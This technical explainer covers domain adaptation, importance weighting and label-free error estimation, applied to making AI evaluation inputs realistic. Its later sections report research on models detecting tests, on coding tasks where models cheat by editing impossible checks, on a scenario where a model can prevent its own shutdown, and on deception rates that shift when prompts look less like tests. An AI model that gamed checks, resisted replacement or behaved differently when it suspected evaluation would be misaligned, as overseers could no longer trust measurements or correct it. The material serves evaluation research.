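The second line of the loop is the schedule that Ganin and colleagues used, without tuning it, in their image experiments. $\lambda$ starts at 0 and reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training, 0.85 after a quarter and 0.99 at the halfway point. Early in training the domain classifier is still close to random, so its gradient is mostly noise, and a small $\lambda$ limits how much that noise affects the features.

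### One update in numbers

A network with one weight in each part can illustrate a full training step. Let $x = 1$ if a message contains an order number and $x = -1$ otherwise, and let the only feature be $f = wx$. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the label predictor assigns probability $\sigma(vf)$ to "positive", and the domain classifier assigns probability $\sigma(uf)$ to "synthetic". The weights start at $w = 1$, $v = 1$ and $u = 2$, with $\lambda = 1$ and a step size of 0.1. The batch contains a positive staff message with an order number and a customer message without one.

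The staff message has $f = 1$. The label predictor gives the correct label a probability of 73.1%, and the domain classifier gives "synthetic" 88.1%. The customer message has $f = -1$, and the domain classifier gives "synthetic" 11.9%. The domain classifier is therefore correct about both messages, with fairly high confidence.

For the log loss, the gradient at each output is the predicted probability minus the correct answer, which is 1 or 0. Multiplying back to $w$ gives

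$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial w} = (0.731 - 1)\cdot 1 \cdot 1 = -0.269,$$

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial w} = (0.881 - 1)\cdot 2 \cdot 1 + (0.119 - 0)\cdot 2 \cdot (-1) = -0.477.$$

Both gradients are negative, so a larger $w$ would lower both losses. Without the reversal layer, $w$ would rise to 1.075 and the two messages would become easier to separate. The layer changes −0.477 to +0.477, so the total gradient becomes 0.208 and $w$ falls to $1 - 0.1 \times 0.208 = 0.979$.

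The other two weights follow their ordinary gradients, so $v$ rises to 1.027 and $u$ to 2.024. The domain classifier is now slightly more sensitive to the feature, but the feature differs less between the messages, and the probability that the staff message is synthetic drops from 88.1% to 87.9%. The task loss alone would have raised $w$ to 1.027. The order number helps with both predictions, and at this value of $\lambda$ the reversed domain gradient outweighs the task gradient, so $w$ falls.

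### Choosing λ without real labels

The shop cannot choose $\lambda$ by checking which value gives the best predictions on customer messages, because it has no labels for them. For their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues trained a network on labelled synthetic data for each setting and used it to label the real data. They then trained a second network in the opposite direction, from the real data and its predicted labels back to the synthetic data, and compared its predictions with the known synthetic labels. They chose the setting with the lowest error in this comparison.

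Clavijo and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by comparing the distributions of the label predictor's scores in the two domains. Among the values that made these distributions most similar, they took the one that gave the best predictions on the labelled domain. Their second domain was also a simulation, so they could check the choice afterwards against the true labels. Without adaptation, the network had an AUROC of 0.776 in the labelled domain and 0.657 in the other. The chosen $\lambda$ lowered the first to 0.757 and raised the second to 0.756. Larger values of $\lambda$ made both worse.

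The training can also be unstable. Clavijo and colleagues had to abandon a popular optimiser because the task loss oscillated severely. About 0.7% of 3,000 runs had sudden large spikes in both losses, and the spikes became more frequent as $\lambda$ grew. Replacing the domain classifier's log loss with a linear one made results more consistent across runs and sped up convergence, but roughly doubled the share of runs with spikes.

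### Results on synthetic digits and traffic signs

In two experiments, Ganin and colleagues trained networks on synthetic images and tested them on photographs. For digits, they generated about 500,000 images from Windows fonts, varying the position, orientation, colours and blur, and tested on photographs of house numbers. For traffic signs, they used 100,000 synthetic images of 43 kinds of sign, and about 31,000 unlabelled photographs for the adaptation.

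| Training data | Accuracy on house numbers | Accuracy on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled synthetic images only | 86.7% | 79.0% |
| Labelled synthetic images and unlabelled photographs, with gradient reversal | 91.1% | 88.7% |
| Labelled photographs | 92.2% | 99.8% |

Gradient reversal closed about 80% of the gap for digits and 46% for signs. For signs, Ganin and colleagues also tried adding 430 labelled photographs, ten of each kind of sign, to the synthetic images and unlabelled photographs. This combination gave the lowest error, but they did not test it thoroughly.

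The method failed when the domains were too far apart. A network trained on handwritten digits recognised only about 25% of the house numbers, and adaptation did not help. In the other direction, from house numbers to handwriting, adaptation raised accuracy from 54.9% to 73.9%.

The gains were much smaller on text. Ganin and colleagues trained networks to tell favourable from unfavourable Amazon reviews of one kind of product and tested them on another, for example from books to kitchen appliances. Across the twelve pairs of training and test products, accuracy averaged 76.3% with gradient reversal and 76.1% without. When both networks started from features that another unsupervised method had already learnt, the averages were 81.3% and 80.3%. Those features helped adaptation even though a classifier could separate the domains more easily on them than on the raw text. This fits the theory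 poorly, because it shows that features can transfer well even when a classifier can separate the domains.

These results date from 2015, and the networks were tiny by current standards. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test in *RLSbench*, comparing 13 adaptation methods, including this one, on 14 collections of images, text and tabular data. They varied how common each class was in the target domain, which gave 560 pairs of domains, and trained more than 30,000 models. Adaptation often beat training on the labelled domain alone when the class proportions stayed the same, but the popular methods often did worse than no adaptation when the proportions shifted severely.

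### When positive cases are more common in the test set

Suppose that half of the staff's messages are positive but only 10% of the customers' messages are, and that training has matched the features perfectly. The label predictor receives only the features, so it must label the same share of messages positive in both domains. If it makes no mistakes on staff messages, this share is 50%. It therefore labels 500 out of 1,000 customer messages positive, but at most 100 of those really are, so at least 400 predictions are wrong.

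The argument generalises. Let $p$ be the share of positive cases in a domain. A predictor that flags a different share must make errors on at least the difference, and the flagged shares in the two domains can differ by no more than the total variation distance between the features. It follows that

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{synthetic}} + \mathrm{err}_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; |p_{\text{synthetic}} - p_{\text{real}}| - \mathrm{TV}(\text{features}).$$

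With the shop's figures and perfectly matched features, the two error rates add up to at least 40%, however well the training goes. The shop could do better with features that match less closely. If a domain classifier could still separate them with 70% accuracy, TV would be at least 0.4 and the inequality would no longer rule out perfect prediction.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a result of this kind for any method that seeks matching features. They measure distance with the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$, which also runs from 0 to 1 and is based on how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. Whenever the labels differ between domains at least as much as the features do,

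$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{synthetic}} + \mathrm{err}_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \left( d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{labels}) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{features}) \right)^2 .$$

For the shop, this gives a combined error of at least 7.3%, far below the 40% obtained by counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. They show that it still holds if each domain has its own feature extractor, so a more flexible network does not avoid the problem. A follow-up paper, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), concludes that methods which match features while minimising error on labelled data are "fundamentally flawed" when the class proportions differ.

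Zhao and colleagues also saw this effect in training when they ran gradient reversal on four pairs of digit datasets with unequal proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the unlabelled dataset rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the labelled dataset kept improving. Someone who could see only the labelled results would have kept training after accuracy on the unlabelled dataset had peaked.

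### Test sets enriched with dangerous cases

Evaluators often create this mismatch on purpose. If 50 of the shop's 1,000 test messages ask for a neighbour's address, but only one real conversation in 100,000 does, such requests are 5,000 times as common in the synthetic data as in the real data, and the domain classifier will use them as a clue that a message is synthetic. Gradient reversal then pushes the network towards features that make these requests resemble everyday customer messages, so the distinction the evaluator most needs is among the first that training tries to remove.

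If the features matched perfectly and the label predictor flagged every address request in the staff's set and nothing else, it would flag 5% of customer messages. That is 5,000 flags per 100,000 messages, only one of which is a genuine attempt, and the predictor might miss that one.

The usual remedy is to equalise the two domains' class proportions when training the domain classifier. If half of the staff's messages and 10% of the customers' are positive, the shop can give each positive staff message a weight of 0.2 in the domain loss and each negative one a weight of 1.8. The weighted staff set is then 10% positive, so matching its features to the customers' no longer conflicts with accurate prediction. The label predictor can still train on the unweighted messages. Clavijo and colleagues did this for collisions in which only about 5% of events were the kind they sought.

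The weights require an estimate of the real proportion. In Clavijo and colleagues' data, an estimate that was off by a factor of two changed the AUROC by only 1.4%. The same mistake could matter more for the shop. If it weights the staff messages to be 5% positive when 10% of customer messages are positive, a predictor that makes no errors on staff messages will flag only 5% of customer messages and miss at least half of the positive ones. By labelling 400 randomly chosen customer messages, the shop could estimate a proportion of 10% to within about three percentage points.

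Garg and colleagues avoid hand labelling by using the network's predictions. On each pass through the data, they resample both the labelled and the unlabelled examples so that all classes are equally common, using the current predictions as labels for the unlabelled ones. After training, they adjust the predictor's output to account for the estimated true class proportions. This often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when the class proportions shifted greatly, and made almost no difference when they did not shift. A related technique failed for Clavijo and colleagues because their predicted labels were so unreliable that the gap between the domains returned to its size before adaptation. Even the adapted network had difficulty distinguishing the classes in their problem, which may explain the different outcomes.

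Neither approach works for something that happens once in 100,000 messages, since the shop would have to label 100,000 messages to expect a single example. Leaving the address requests out of the domain loss and aligning only ordinary messages would be safer, but the network could then learn to recognise address requests by the way staff write them.

### Matching features with the wrong labels

Equal class proportions do not guarantee success either. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. In the labelled domain, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the upper half is positive. In the unlabelled domain, they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the lower half is positive. A predictor that labels everything between −½ and 1½ positive is always right in both domains.

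If the feature extractor adds 1 to the inputs from the labelled domain and subtracts 1 from the others, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can separate them. But the positive cases are in the upper half of that range in one domain and in the lower half in the other, so a predictor that makes no errors on the labelled data is wrong about every unlabelled example.

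Something similar could happen at the shop. Suppose the staff write positive messages as blunt demands and negative ones as polite questions, while customers are blunt about late parcels and polite when they hope for a refund they are not entitled to. If half the messages in each set are positive, bluntness is equally common in both, so the domain classifier cannot use it to tell them apart. But a label predictor that learned from the staff's messages to treat bluntness as positive would swap the labels on the customers' messages.

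In the Ben-David bound, the divergence for Zhao and colleagues' example falls to 0 while $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1. The shop would have no warning, since it cannot calculate $\gamma$ without real labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes more generally that matching features can introduce an error that nobody can observe. Ganin and colleagues' round trip might not reveal this error, because if the second network arrived at the same features, it would reverse the reversed labels and score perfectly on the synthetic data.

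A small set of labelled customer messages is the most direct protection. With 200 of them, the shop could at least tell whether its predictor is right about 90% of the time or 40%. It would have to avoid using them for training or for choosing $\lambda$.

### What a fresh classifier recovers

Even the claim that the features match needs checking. If the domain classifier's accuracy is 50% during training, the features may contain no trace of the source, or the classifier may not have adapted to them yet, since they change at every step. A new classifier trained after the features have stopped changing does not have this problem.

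Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the difference on tweets. They trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and used gradient reversal to remove information about the writer. Their proxy for race was whether the tweet was in African-American or Standard American English. Every attribute was evenly balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

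In the sentiment task, the adversarial classifier's accuracy fell to 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. A fresh classifier of the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On features of 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. The inequality between accuracy and total variation distance therefore puts the two groups' features at least 0.19 apart, before allowing for sampling error, although the adversarial classifier's accuracy suggested no distance.

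The other combinations gave similar results, with the adversarial classifier at around 50% each time.

| Task and hidden attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversarial training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable information in the sentiment task, but very little of the information about gender or age. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversarial classifiers, higher values of $\lambda$ and up to ten adversarial classifiers at once. Using five reduced the fresh classifier's accuracy in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed all of the information.

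Fresh classifiers also did better than chance on the tweets the network was trained on, at 58% to 64%, so the problem was not that the network had cleaned only those tweets. Rare words may be part of the reason. A word that occurs only a few times receives few updates during training, so its link to one group can survive. The tweets that fresh classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words than those on which they disagreed. The shop's messages would pose the same difficulty because they are full of product names, places and misspellings that each occur only once or twice.

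Ganin and colleagues trained new classifiers on their aligned review features to compute the proxy A-distance, and found the domains less separable than with ordinary training. But these classifiers were linear, and a linear classifier can miss differences in how features combine. Suppose staff messages are either long and formal or short and casual, while customers' messages are either long and casual or short and formal, with equal numbers of all four kinds. Length and formality then have the same average in both domains, and a linear probe fitted with the usual log loss gives every message a probability of one half. A small network that can combine the two features separates the domains perfectly.

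Research on concept removal has run into the same limit. It tries to delete one attribute from the fixed features of a trained network, which for the shop would be whether a message is synthetic. Exact methods that need no adversarial training can stop linear probes from recovering the attribute. According to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), nonlinear predictors can still recover it afterwards, and preventing that is largely an open problem.

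In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove the attribute gradually and measure how much useful information disappears along the way. They find that removing more of the attribute also removes more useful information, but that the loss is smaller for the features of more capable models, which keep different attributes better separated. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) observe that earlier nonlinear methods lacked formal guarantees and often sacrificed useful information. They prove that their own method removes an attribute completely if it can reconstruct the original features perfectly and the cleaned features are independent of the attribute across the whole population. The shop has only a sample of messages, so it could test the second condition but not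 confirm it.

The shop should therefore set aside some staff and customer messages before adversarial training begins. After training, it should use the features of those messages to train and test new classifiers, including at least one nonlinear classifier.

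## Choosing and weighting test items with the classifier and aligned features

Suppose the furniture shop has no time to write new test messages and has only its existing 1,000, along with a sample of unlabelled customer messages. The shop can still improve its estimate of the failure rate by using a domain classifier to identify which kinds of message are too common in the test set and which are too rare.

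### From the classifier's output to a weight

Let $D(x)$ be the classifier's estimated probability that message $x$ is real, after training on equal numbers of synthetic and real messages. For the best possible classifier, this is $P_{\text{real}}(x)$ divided by the sum of $P_{\text{real}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{synthetic}}(x)$. Rearranging gives

$$w(x) = \frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)} = \frac{P_{\text{real}}(x)}{P_{\text{synthetic}}(x)},$$

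which is how many times more common the message is in deployment than in the test set. With unequal training sets, the shop would multiply this by the number of synthetic messages and divide by the number of real ones.

Multiplying each test result by its weight cancels the synthetic probabilities, so the weighted average over synthetic messages equals the plain average over real ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{synthetic}}}[w(x) f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{real}}}[f(x)].$$

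Statisticians call this importance weighting. Suppose the two sets differ only in how many messages are short and how many are long:

| | Short messages | Long messages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the test set | 80% | 20% |
| Share of customer messages | 50% | 50% |
| Classifier output $D$ | 0.385 | 0.714 |
| Weight $D/(1-D)$ | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Chatbot's failure rate | 2% | 10% |

The unweighted failure rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. The weighted rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 2% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 10% = 6%, which is also the rate on customer messages.

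The weights are right only if $D$ is an accurate probability. A classifier that output 0.2 for short messages and 0.9 for long ones would sort every message the same way as before, but its weights would be 0.25 and 9. Even after the shop rescaled them to average 1, the estimated failure rate would be 9.2%. The shop could notice the problem before rescaling, because these weights average 2 over the test set and correct weights would average 1.

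### How many items the weighted set is worth

Weighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few messages, which makes it less precise. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = 640.$$

The 1,000 staff messages therefore give an estimate about as precise as one from 640 randomly chosen customer messages. This rule of thumb assumes that failures are unrelated to the weights. In the example, most of the weighted failures come from the 200 long messages, so the estimate is only as precise as one from about 475 customer messages, with a 95% margin of error of 2.1 percentage points.

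The effective sample size falls quickly as the domains become less similar. If only 20 of the 1,000 test messages were long, each would have a weight of 25, and the whole set would have an effective sample size of 78.

### Selecting items instead of weighting them

The shop could also keep all 200 long messages and a random 200 of the short ones, and take a plain average. It would run 600 fewer tests, the expected result would still be 6%, and the margin would grow only from 2.1 to 2.3 points. This saving matters little for a chatbot that answers in seconds, but it could matter a lot for an agent that spends an hour on each task.

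Selecting items to match deployment is different from selecting them to match a larger test set. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, selected questions to match a full benchmark for an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. By choosing questions adaptively, they reproduced the full benchmark's score to within 1.03 percentage points on average with 200 questions, 38.5% of a full run. If the full benchmark had the wrong mix of questions, such a subset would reproduce that error.

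Even sampling directly from real use involves a trade-off between variety and a realistic mix of queries. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a benchmark drawn from about 100,000 monthly queries to a company's language-model platform. Random sampling preserved the mix but produced many near-duplicates, because people and programs often filled in the same templates. Methods that favoured variety distorted the mix. Weighting each item in a varied sample by the number of queries it represents could reconcile the two aims.

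### Why fully aligned features are useless for weighting

If adversarial training aligns the features perfectly, the best classifier outputs $D = 0.5$ for every message and every weight is 1. In the example, the estimate would go back to 3.6%, even though customers still send more long messages than staff do.

Using the full text has the opposite problem. Suppose that 1% of staff messages and 50% of customer messages contain typing errors, independently of length, and that these errors do not affect the chatbot's failure rate. Weighting by both length and typing errors would still give 6% on average, but the 1,000 messages would count as only about 25. The shop needs features that hide the typing errors and keep the length. Gradient reversal alone does not make this distinction, because it tends to remove any difference between the domains that is not needed for the auxiliary network's own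 task.

Features can also omit something important. Importance weighting on the full text needs no special assumption about the chatbot, because identical messages are equally likely to cause a failure whoever wrote them, as long as the chatbot's instructions and other context are the same. Messages that only share the same features may not be equally likely to cause a failure. If customers' long messages often contain two complaints and the chatbot fails on 15% of those long messages, the true overall failure rate is 8.5%, but weighting by length alone still gives 6%.

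Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a mismatch in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. They estimated the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. When they increased the share of less active customers, the importance-weighted estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for an estimate that assumed no change. When they instead imitated a database fault that recorded half the customers as inactive, the weighted estimate was off by 0.16 and the estimate that assumed no change by 0.09. The weights treated active customers with missing records as if they were truly inactive. The shop could make the same mistake if its export dropped the order numbers from half the customer messages.

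### Inputs that the pool lacks

Weighting cannot make up for a kind of message that the staff never wrote. Suppose 10% of customer messages mix two languages, but none of the test messages do. If the weighted failure rate on the other 90% is 6%, that 90% contributes 5.4 percentage points to the overall rate. The mixed-language messages could add from 0 to 10 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere between 5.4% and 15.4%. The weighted estimate would still be 6%, with no sign that the mixed-language messages were missing.

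To help find the gap, the shop can run the classifier on customer messages and read those with $D$ close to 1. Filling the gap requires new inputs from staff or a generator.

Weights also undo a stress test's deliberate oversampling of rare requests. If requests for a neighbour's address make up 5% of the test set but only one in 100,000 real conversations, each gets a weight of 0.0002. That is correct for forecasting the overall failure rate, but the shop should report failures on these requests separately, since they would barely affect the weighted result.

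### Weighting language-model benchmarks

In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied importance weighting to tests of language models. They predicted a model's score on a new programming benchmark from its results on existing ones, without running any code for the new tasks. They fitted a separate density model to each set of prompts, instead of using a domain classifier, and divided one estimated density by the other to get the weights. They also capped extreme weights, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias.

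The predictions of code correctness were off by an average of 1.1 percentage points across four CodeLlama models and nine benchmarks. This is encouraging for the shop, but the CodeLlama models are several generations old. The target was also another benchmark, which may resemble the existing benchmarks more closely than customers' messages resemble the staff's.

Weighting can also use coarser categories. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmarks publish a score weighted by how often each kind of task occurs in deployment, alongside the usual average. Calculating the weighted score requires only the share of each kind of task, which a company could disclose without releasing any conversations.

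### Validation by density ratio

The shop also has to choose $\lambda$ and other settings for its auxiliary network without labelled customer messages. In *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, You, Wang and colleagues (2019) do this with importance weights. For each candidate network, they train a small domain classifier on the network's features, turn the classifier's outputs into weights, and calculate the weighted error on held-out labelled synthetic data. They choose the candidate with the lowest weighted error.

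Partly aligned features are an advantage here, because the domains overlap more and the weights vary less. You and colleagues reduce the remaining noise with a control variate, a correction based on the fact that correct weights average 1. If $L$ is a message's weighted error and $W$ its weight, the estimate is

$$\text{mean}(L) + \eta\,(\text{mean}(W) - 1), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\text{Cov}(L, W)}{\text{Var}(W)}.$$

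The same correction works for the chatbot's failure rate. Suppose the shop tests a random sample of its messages, and 22% of the sampled messages happen to be long instead of 20%. The average weight is then 1.0375 and the weighted failure rate is 6.475%. Here $\eta$ is about −0.127, so the correction subtracts 0.475 percentage points and restores the estimate to 6%.

You and colleagues tested their method on VisDA, a collection in which networks learn from computer-generated images and must recognise objects in photographs. Each way of choosing the settings led to a network with a different accuracy on the photographs:

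| Basis for choosing the settings | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| Unweighted error on synthetic images | 66.36% |
| Weighted error, features from before adaptation | 54.72% |
| Weighted error, adapted features | 70.22% |
| Weighted error, adapted features and control variate | 72.42% |
| Error on labelled photographs | 72.55% |

Weighting with unadapted features did worse than not weighting, because the domains were so far apart on those features that the weights became unstable. With adapted features and the control variate, the choice was almost as good as one made with the real labels.

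However, the method requires inputs with the same features to have the same chance of each label in both domains. It therefore cannot detect the reversed labels in Zhao and colleagues' example, where every weight would be 1 and the estimated error 0%. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021) analysed the existing label-free criteria in *Tune it the Right Way* and found them "not very effective" for choosing settings. They proposed a criterion based on how similar the inputs are to one another, and reported that it is simpler and works better.

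### Estimating errors with domain-invariant predictors

Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, use aligned features to estimate how often a classifier is wrong on unlabelled real data. Suppose the shop has a sorter that labels messages as refund requests or not. They would train a second network, which they call a check model, with gradient reversal. They would then train it further to disagree with the sorter on as many customer messages as possible, while keeping its error on staff messages low and its features aligned. The estimate of the sorter's error rate on customer messages is the share of those messages on which the two models disagree.

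The estimate can be off by at most the check model's error rate. If the sorter and the check model disagree on 12% of customer messages and the check model is wrong on 4%, the sorter is wrong on between 8% and 16%. The shop doesn't know the check model's error rate, so it has to assume that networks with aligned features and few errors on staff messages also do well on customer messages. As with gradient reversal generally, that assumption can be false if the proportion of refund requests differs between the two domains.

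Chuang and colleagues' estimates of ordinary classifiers' error rates were off by an average of 7.3 percentage points on digits and 3.4 on everyday objects. Estimates based on the drop in the classifiers' confidence were off by 40.6 and 10.6 points, and those based on the Ben-David bound by 45.0 and 28.1. However, adding too many layers to the check model's feature extractor raised the error on the unlabelled domain by as much as 19.8 points over the best design, since a more flexible extractor has more ways to match the features wrongly.

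### Newer estimates without labels

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) argue that Chuang and colleagues' method needs too much computation and tuning for modern deep networks. They keep the second predictor that disagrees on real data, but make it a linear classifier, called a critic, and do not require aligned features. The discrepancy $\Delta$ is the critic's disagreement on real data minus its disagreement on synthetic data. Adding $\Delta$ and an allowance for chance to the error on synthetic data gives an upper limit on the real error, provided the true labels do not produce a larger discrepancy than the critic does.

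Aligned features make that condition less likely to hold. Labelling a message real whenever the critic and the sorter disagree gives a domain classifier with accuracy $(1+\Delta)/2$. If they disagree on 40% of customer messages and 2% of staff messages, $\Delta$ is 0.38 and the accuracy is 69%. If adversarial training has made the features so similar that no classifier exceeds 52%, $\Delta$ is at most 0.04. The limit then adds at most four points to the error on staff messages, before the allowance for chance, however badly the sorter does on customer messages.

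*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) refines the method with a domain classifier. It gives less weight to the critic's disagreement on real inputs that resemble synthetic ones, since the predictor should do about as well on these as on the synthetic data. The paper's comparison, mostly on images, also includes two confidence-based accuracy estimates. One uses the predictor's average confidence on real inputs. The other sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled inputs above it matches the predictor's accuracy on them, then uses the share of real inputs above that threshold as the estimate.

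| Method | Average error, ordinary features | Accuracy not overestimated | Average error, adversarially aligned features | Accuracy not overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% of cases | 10.9 points | 3% of cases |
| Confidence threshold | 6.6 points | 29% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg's limit | 15.3 points | 99% | 8.8 points | 75% |
| Mishra and Liu's limit | 11.9 points | 93% | 7.4 points | 73% |

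The confidence threshold gave the closest estimates on ordinary features, but in most cases it overestimated the predictor's performance. For a release decision, the shop might prefer a cautious limit, even if it is less accurate on average. Chuang and colleagues report smaller errors, but on different and easier collections, so their results don't show that their method would beat these methods. Mishra and Liu warn that aligned features can also make the domains appear to overlap because the features have lost information about real inputs.

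Work from 2026 still relies on assumptions. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports errors mostly below 10 percentage points for a method that compares a detector's outputs with the class proportions in its training data. Those proportions would mislead a shop whose staff deliberately over-represented refund requests in the examples they wrote. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that if inputs and labels can change together in any way, more unlabelled inputs reveal how the inputs are distributed but not how they relate to the labels.

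### Which methods suit chatbots and agents

Importance weighting also works for open-ended answers because it requires only one score per test item. A person, a program or another model can assign the score, for either a single reply or a long task.

The classifier's input should include only what exists before the tested model acts, such as the customer's first message or an agent's task and files. Suppose the shop trained it on whole conversations, using logs from an older chatbot that rarely made forbidden promises. The classifier would learn to treat such promises as a sign of a test and give those conversations low weights. The weighted failure rate would then move towards the older chatbot's rate, regardless of how often the new chatbot made such promises. Weights based only on the opening still cannot correct how the simulated customer reacts in later messages.

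Check models and critics are harder to use because they need a clear definition of disagreement. Two replies can refuse the same refund in different words, or agree on the refund and differ on whether the customer must return the sofa. Mishra and Liu leave the extension to language models for future work. Confidence is not a ready substitute for disagreement. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), a range of label-free confidence measures did little better than chance at identifying wrong long-form answers from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, two older open models. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) had more success measuring how consistent a language model was with a smaller student model, but the language model's task was to assign labels.

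These methods could still help check the grader, the classifier that decides whether a reply contains a forbidden promise. If the chatbot makes such promises in 1% of real conversations, and the grader catches them all but also flags 3% of harmless replies, the measured rate is about 4%. Check models or critics could estimate the grader's error on real conversations because its answer is always yes or no. A few hundred hand-labelled conversations would give the shop a more reliable estimate.

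## Realistic inputs without adversarial training

Weighting cannot supply messages that the furniture shop's staff never wrote, and training a generator against a domain classifier takes real inputs, computing power and careful checking. Several groups have made tests more realistic without adversarial training, by giving a simulator real material, rewriting test prompts, searching among drafts during a test, or replaying real conversations. An adversarially trained generator would have to beat these methods to justify the extra work.

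### Giving the simulator real material

In a Petri test, the auditor normally invents all of the tested model's input, including its standing instructions (the system prompt), tool descriptions and the files it works on. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a directory of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, with an index and advice on using them. The auditor could browse the directory and copy or adapt whatever suited the test.

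The main experiment used five coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Each codebase has a real bug, but one of its automated checks also contains a condition that no correct code can meet. The user asks the model to fix the code without touching the checks, so editing the impossible condition counts as cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and the tested model, with ten runs per task. The rise in average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% comes from these tests. Real prompts and tool definitions without the codebases also helped substantially, and codebases less relevant to the task worked only slightly worse.

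With real material, the judge cited "too clean" much less often as its reason for spotting a test, and it also cited unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a larger codebase was harder for the auditor to keep track of.

The added realism did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more, but the error bars were large. Recognising a test may have little effect on this kind of cheating. The improved tests may also still have been too recognisable, since the judge identified about two-thirds of them, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, because with 50 runs per condition and cheating rates near 50%,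 the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points.

Real material helped much less when the situation itself looked suspicious. In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 receives alerts that a newer model is about to replace it, and it can prevent the shutdown. Against the mixed set of coding sessions and unusual chats, the win rate stayed near 0% even with real material. A more detailed and plausible version reached 15.0%, and real material raised that only to 19.3%. But real material consistently improved the win rate on three harmless coding tasks.

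The shop's main problem is the wording of its customers' messages, and the results on wording are discouraging. In tests of whether a model flatters or gives in to users, Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor many real opening messages from people in unusual or vulnerable situations as inspiration for its own, but the win rate hardly improved. Pasting fifty real emails into a generator's instructions may therefore not be enough, and a generator trained on real messages might do better.

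### Rewriting prompts with a probe

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) rewords 371 existing test prompts, all short role-plays that give a model a reason to lie. In one, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid the blame, and the manager asks what happened. The original prompts were not written to resemble real use.

A linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, first scores how much each prompt resembles real use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes seven new versions of each prompt, with instructions to remove labels and formatting, shorten the text and make it conversational while keeping the facts and the intent. The highest-scoring version replaces the original if its score is higher than the original's. Six models then answer both the original and the selected prompts, and language-model judges label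 each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

The average probe score rose by 30%, and the share of prompts above the probe's threshold for real use went from 14.8% to 26.4%. Random changes to the sentences left that share at 15.1%. Nearly three-quarters of the selected prompts therefore still looked like tests to the probe, but most models' answers changed a great deal:

| Model | Honest answers | Deceptive answers | Refusals |
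|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +16.7 points | −39.1 points | +22.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.2 | −35.6 | +22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +31.5 | −29.1 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.1 | −23.5 | +18.3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | +7.8 | −22.6 | +14.8 |
| GPT OSS 20B | +1.3 | −2.7 | +1.3 |

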